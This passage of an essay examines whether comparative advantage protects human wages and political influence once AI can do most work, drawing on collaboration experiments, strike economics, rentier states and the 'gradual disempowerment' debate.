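A much larger body of experiments is less encouraging. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The same researchers had found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations in 2024, when most of the systems were of older kinds.

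*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, combinations of people and AI gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 against AI alone when the AI was better. In a test of identifying birds from photographs, described by MIT Sloan, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an opposite case, in which people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, people would probably be poor checkers of AI in the world Smith describes, where AI is better at everything.

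It is less damaging to comparative advantage itself, which is a reason to divide the work between people and AI rather than have a person second-guess the AI. Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who leaves the scans to AI and concentrates on talking to patients and deciding with other doctors what to do. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this is a correlation.

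A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba provides similar evidence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, followed 647 customer-service workers through 680,676 chats in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent that took their standard chats, while they handled the others themselves. The rest worked without the agent. Customers gave the standard chats substantially lower ratings when the agent took them. Supervisors could fix a chat when the agent had hit a technical problem, but did less well once the customer was upset. They also had more attention for the chats they handled themselves, and service as a whole became faster with no material change in quality. Alibaba did not try the agent without supervisors, so the experiment does not show how much they added. The company used software to watch for failing chats because its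 workers could not monitor them all.

### Costs that the law sets

The time it takes to explain a job or find a mistake depends on the abilities of people and machines. Legislators impose other costs, which can work for or against human employment. With the illustrative numbers above, a person whose work saves $10 an hour could earn $6 and live on it. A minimum wage of $7 would raise the employer's total cost to $11, so the job would disappear.

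Licensing, by contrast, protects human work. If only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, no amount of compute can replace the signature, and the price of compute no longer limits what the doctor can charge. Some laws require human involvement more generally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites European rules that call for human intervention in automated decisions, and warns that people who have to approve every decision end up rubber-stamping them when the volume is high. A person can earn a living by giving these approvals, but the job exists only because of the rule, and the employer would save money if legislators repealed it.

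Rules requiring disclosure of AI use might protect some human work without reserving it for people. Kahn describes a study of beauty advertisements in which those made entirely by AI drew 19 per cent more clicks. But when people learned that AI had made the advertisements, they were almost a third less likely to buy the product.

Liability is harder to classify because it can either protect human jobs or threaten them. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to hire expert checkers where failures would be expensive, as in healthcare and finance, and to do without them where the harm is spread across many people or the penalties are low. They therefore want governments to make companies pay for the damage their AI does, which would create demand for checking. But this protects human jobs only as long as people prevent more harm than they cause. Once machines operate more safely than any surgeon,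 a hospital could face lawsuits for using a human surgeon. A licensing rule would keep the surgeon employed even then, but patients would be less safe than with the machine.

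## Why gains from trade do not settle who holds power

Suppose the optimists are right about wages. AI can do everything, but compute stays scarce, supervision costs little, and everyone who wants a job has one that pays well. People could still lose most of their influence over the economy and the state, because a person can gain from a trade without being able to bargain for much of the gain, and can earn a good wage without having any say in government.

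### A good price and a weak position

The share of the gain each side can get depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses the deal. In the earlier example, the AI's owner and the human cook both gain at any price between half a report and two reports per meal. If a second cook offers meals for 0.6 of a report, the AI's owner will pay no more than that, and the first cook gains only a tenth of a report per meal. If instead a neighbour offers the cook 1.5 reports per meal, the owner has to match the offer, and the cook gets two thirds of the gain.

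With a million AIs, some of which had to cook, meals traded for two reports each. That is the best rate the cook can get, and it gives the cook the entire gain from trade. The owner gains nothing, because an AI could write two reports in the time it takes to cook a meal. If the cook threatened to stop, the owner would have no reason to offer anything to prevent it, so the cook has no leverage at this rate.

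The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* that a country gains influence over a trading partner when the partner would lose more if trade stopped, and would take longer to find other buyers and suppliers. One of his main cases was Nazi Germany, which bought farm goods from its smaller neighbours at generous prices. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Because Bulgaria gained from this trade, Germany could put pressure on it by threatening to stop trading.

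### What a general strike would cost

Workers as a whole have far more leverage today than the cook, because production requires them. Suppose output is K^0.4 L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour, so workers receive 60 per cent of income. The table compares this economy with one in which machines can do everything and human work adds 1 per cent to the total. Output is 100 in both before workers strike.

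| | Output is K^0.4 L^0.6, labour's share is 60% | Output is additive, labour's share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output if half the workers stop | 66 | 99.5 |
| Output if all the workers stop | 0 | 99 |
| Owners' income before the strike | 40 | 99 |
| Owners' income if all the workers stop | 0 | 99 |

Labour's share of income is 60 per cent in the first economy and 1 per cent in the second, additive economy. A total strike would stop all output in the first but reduce output by only 1 per cent in the second. Owners would lose their whole income in the first economy and nothing in the second, where the lost output equals the wages they no longer pay. They would still lose nothing if labour's share of the additive economy were 30 per cent. A government that taxed wages would lose a noticeable amount of revenue at that share, but very little at 1 per cent.

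Restrepo describes the arrival of AGI as a shift from the first kind of economy to the second. In his closing remarks, he writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". He is writing about meaning and the recognition people get from doing work that others depend on, but the remark applies equally to bargaining.

The calculation leaves out the time it takes to replace people. When President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, the government needed years to rebuild the workforce. An employer whose machines already do the same job would need only more compute to replace strikers. Workers' leverage also need not decline smoothly. As long as only people can do some essential task, those who do it can halt production, however small their share of income. They lose this power when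 machines can do it too.

Some jobs may survive because customers want a human. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that top chess players still have jobs even though chess engines are cheaper and play much better. A strike by the players would end professional chess, but governments could function without it.

An exchange in February 2026 concerned the difference between having a job and having leverage. In *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*, the essayist David Oks argued that what matters is whether adding a person to the production process can still increase or improve the output. In a reply titled *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, the LessWrong writer claywren granted much of this but denied that it supports Oks's conclusion that ordinary people need not worry. Claywren's reason was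 that it leaves open how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, how much bargaining power workers will have and who will own the machines.

The additive economy supports claywren's point. Every worker in it adds something to output, so it passes Oks's test, yet the owners would lose nothing if all the workers left. Claywren also argues that past technological change turned out well because of deliberate measures such as labour law, competition law and social insurance. Workers won many of those measures partly by striking or threatening to strike, which suggests that new protections will be easier to win while strikes can still cause employers losses.

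### Why states came to serve their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025, full version) applies similar reasoning to governments. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for money and soldiers. States paid for schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to get motivated armies. Even autocracies had to invest in education, which, according to the paper, helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations.

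AI could remove much of a government's dependence on its people. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies' profits, the government no longer needs a productive population to fund it. If machines replace soldiers and police, it loses the people who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and has less reason to fear angering the communities they come from. The paper also predicts that AI will take over some of the work of officials and judges, who now use discretion in applying the law.

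Duvenaud summed up the argument to 80,000 Hours by saying, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He added that people whose only income was a state payment could get ahead only by campaigning for a larger one. He expects this to make politics so unstable that governments would have a reason to take power away from their citizens.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a closely related argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The name refers to the resource curse, in which some countries with valuable oil or minerals tend to be badly governed because rulers who can live off the resource have little reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine expect AGI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people. They want AI developed in ways that keep people economically relevant.

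History only partly supports Duvenaud's maxim. North Korea depends on its citizens for farming, industry and a very large army, yet he mentions it in the same interview as an example of horrible government. When the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, wages rose in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land. A ruler who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and working, but they gain influence only if they can leave or refuse to work.

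### Who enforces the right to be left alone

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. It does not cover cases where a stronger party could do better by taking the weaker party's property. Courts, police and ultimately political power protect that property and the right to refuse a deal, so citing the theorem as evidence that people will keep their power would be circular.

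Powerful groups can take resources from others without violence or even breaking the law. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Four futures for cognitive labor* suggests that AI companies may eventually want people's land but not their labour, and compares this to the enclosures in England. Landowners there fenced off fields and commons that villagers had long used, often under acts of a Parliament that included landowners and that most villagers could not vote for. Duvenaud gives a milder modern example in his interview with 80,000 Hours. People already defend property taxes by arguing that they push older owners out of houses larger than they need, and he can imagine that reasoning being applied to humans in general in a machine economy.

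A well-paid job does offer some protection. Duvenaud points out that people who lose their savings today can rebuild them by working, whereas people who live entirely on investments may never recover from a loss. If comparative advantage keeps wages high, it preserves this fallback. The protection is limited, however, because a government that can seize savings can also tax wages.

### Can people lose power and still prosper?

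In a reply to Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow without their members becoming worse off. The aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily suffer, and most other people gained. Although Barnett predicted that wages might fall below subsistence, he expects that people could similarly prosper by trading with AIs and living on legally protected assets, as retirees do now. He also thinks that AIs may themselves deserve moral consideration, in which case human control should not be the only goal.

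According to this reply, relative disempowerment would occur but would not have to be bad. Barnett drew a similar distinction in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He complained that the paper's definition of disempowerment did not separate worse outcomes from a world in which people receive less than 1 per cent of income but live well.

Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson from the aristocracy. He says English landowners had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer. Neither version describes a catastrophe. But British aristocrats declined under a state they had long controlled, and the House of Lords could veto legislation until 1911. Russian landowners lost their estates after the 1917 revolution. How well a declining class lives can depend heavily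 on who controls the state, and Barnett's reply depends on the law continuing to protect people who have little power.

### Owners and officials

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, questions both the economic and the political steps of the argument for gradual disempowerment. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but he points out that someone will own the AI and that by default the owners will be human. They could have AI invest their money. If AIs earned wages, competition between copies might drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson accepts that few people would own much, so he expects economic power to become concentrated in a small group, but he sees no reason why humans as a whole would lose it.

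Davidson takes a similar view of the state. He thinks ordinary citizens may well lose influence, but he cannot see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose theirs as long as AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its operators want. These leaders would be few in number, with truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate before they all lost control. He guesses that all humans losing power to aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

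Kulveit answered in the comments that shares and taxes protect people only if the state enforces property rights and passes the money on, so people would depend more on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now, since property already relies completely on enforcement. The best answer to Davidson is Duvenaud's point about savings.

Kulveit also doubts that formal power will remain real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. If a government's AI systems serve the institution, Kulveit argues, the people nominally in charge will end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power gradually and quietly, since Parliament's supporters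 beheaded one and its leaders helped to drive out another. This criticism of the analogy is fair, and it suggests that officials would notice a serious loss of power and resist it.

Davidson and Kulveit both expect citizens whose work has lost its value to lose influence. They disagree mainly about whether a small elite would keep its influence, which matters less to most people. Davidson proposes that people live on investment income instead of wages. Governments could give everyone money from taxes on AI and require them to invest it and spend only the returns, so that people would eventually have an income without further redistribution. Restrepo suggests something similar, treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues warn that as long as the state distributes the wealth, it has economic leverage over its citizens, whereas it once depended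 on them for taxes. A fund that people own outright would reduce this leverage, provided that later governments did not interfere with it.

### Can voters restrain AI?

Smith expects governments to stop AI from taking the energy and land that people need. American politics in 2026 gives this view some support. His August 2026 Noahpinion post, *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, describes a collapse in public support for data centres. In one series of polls, the share of Americans who opposed a data centre near their home rose from 42 to 71 per cent in about a year. New York imposed a moratorium on new data centres in July, and Texas followed in August. Data centres already use more than 7 per cent of American electricity.

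Voters can evidently still obstruct some of the world's richest companies. But most voters now have jobs and pay taxes, so the episode shows little about what they could do in an economy that no longer depended on them. Smith also notes that a few state bans would not slow AI, because companies can build elsewhere.

Smith favours limits in the long run but opposes a ban now. He argues that data-centre construction is the main source of American growth, and that people would lose jobs and retirement savings if it stopped. Hirschman's problem applies here too, because the more people's incomes depend on AI, through wages or shares, the more they lose by restricting it.

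### Pensioners and oil states

Pensioners are good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop working. They do well in many democracies. Since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension almost every year by whichever is highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Pensioners have sources of influence other than work, since they vote and many own their homes.

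The fact that pensioners keep the vote is weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's work matters. Workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that took away pensioners' votes would also anger the people whose work and taxes it relies on. With full automation, pensioners would lose these allies, although the habit of voting and the laws that protect it might last for a long time.

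Rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, come closer to that situation. They live mainly on income from resources such as oil or minerals. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens face fewer demands from them, and can use the resource income to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The same president has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979, and oil has made the country's income per person high by African standards while much of the population remains poor. Qatar shares its gas wealth generously with its citizens but gives them little say in how the country is run. It abolished elections for its legislative council in 2024, after holding only one. The migrants who do most of the work have even less say, since employers can replace them and the state can deport them.

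Norway is a counterexample. It was an established democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana held competitive elections before diamonds made it rich, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, reported no such effect in 2011.

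Norway and Botswana suggest that democratic institutions can survive a large source of income that needs few workers, such as oil or diamonds, at least if the institutions are in place before the money arrives. However, both countries still rely on their citizens to staff the army, the police and the civil service, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could do those jobs.
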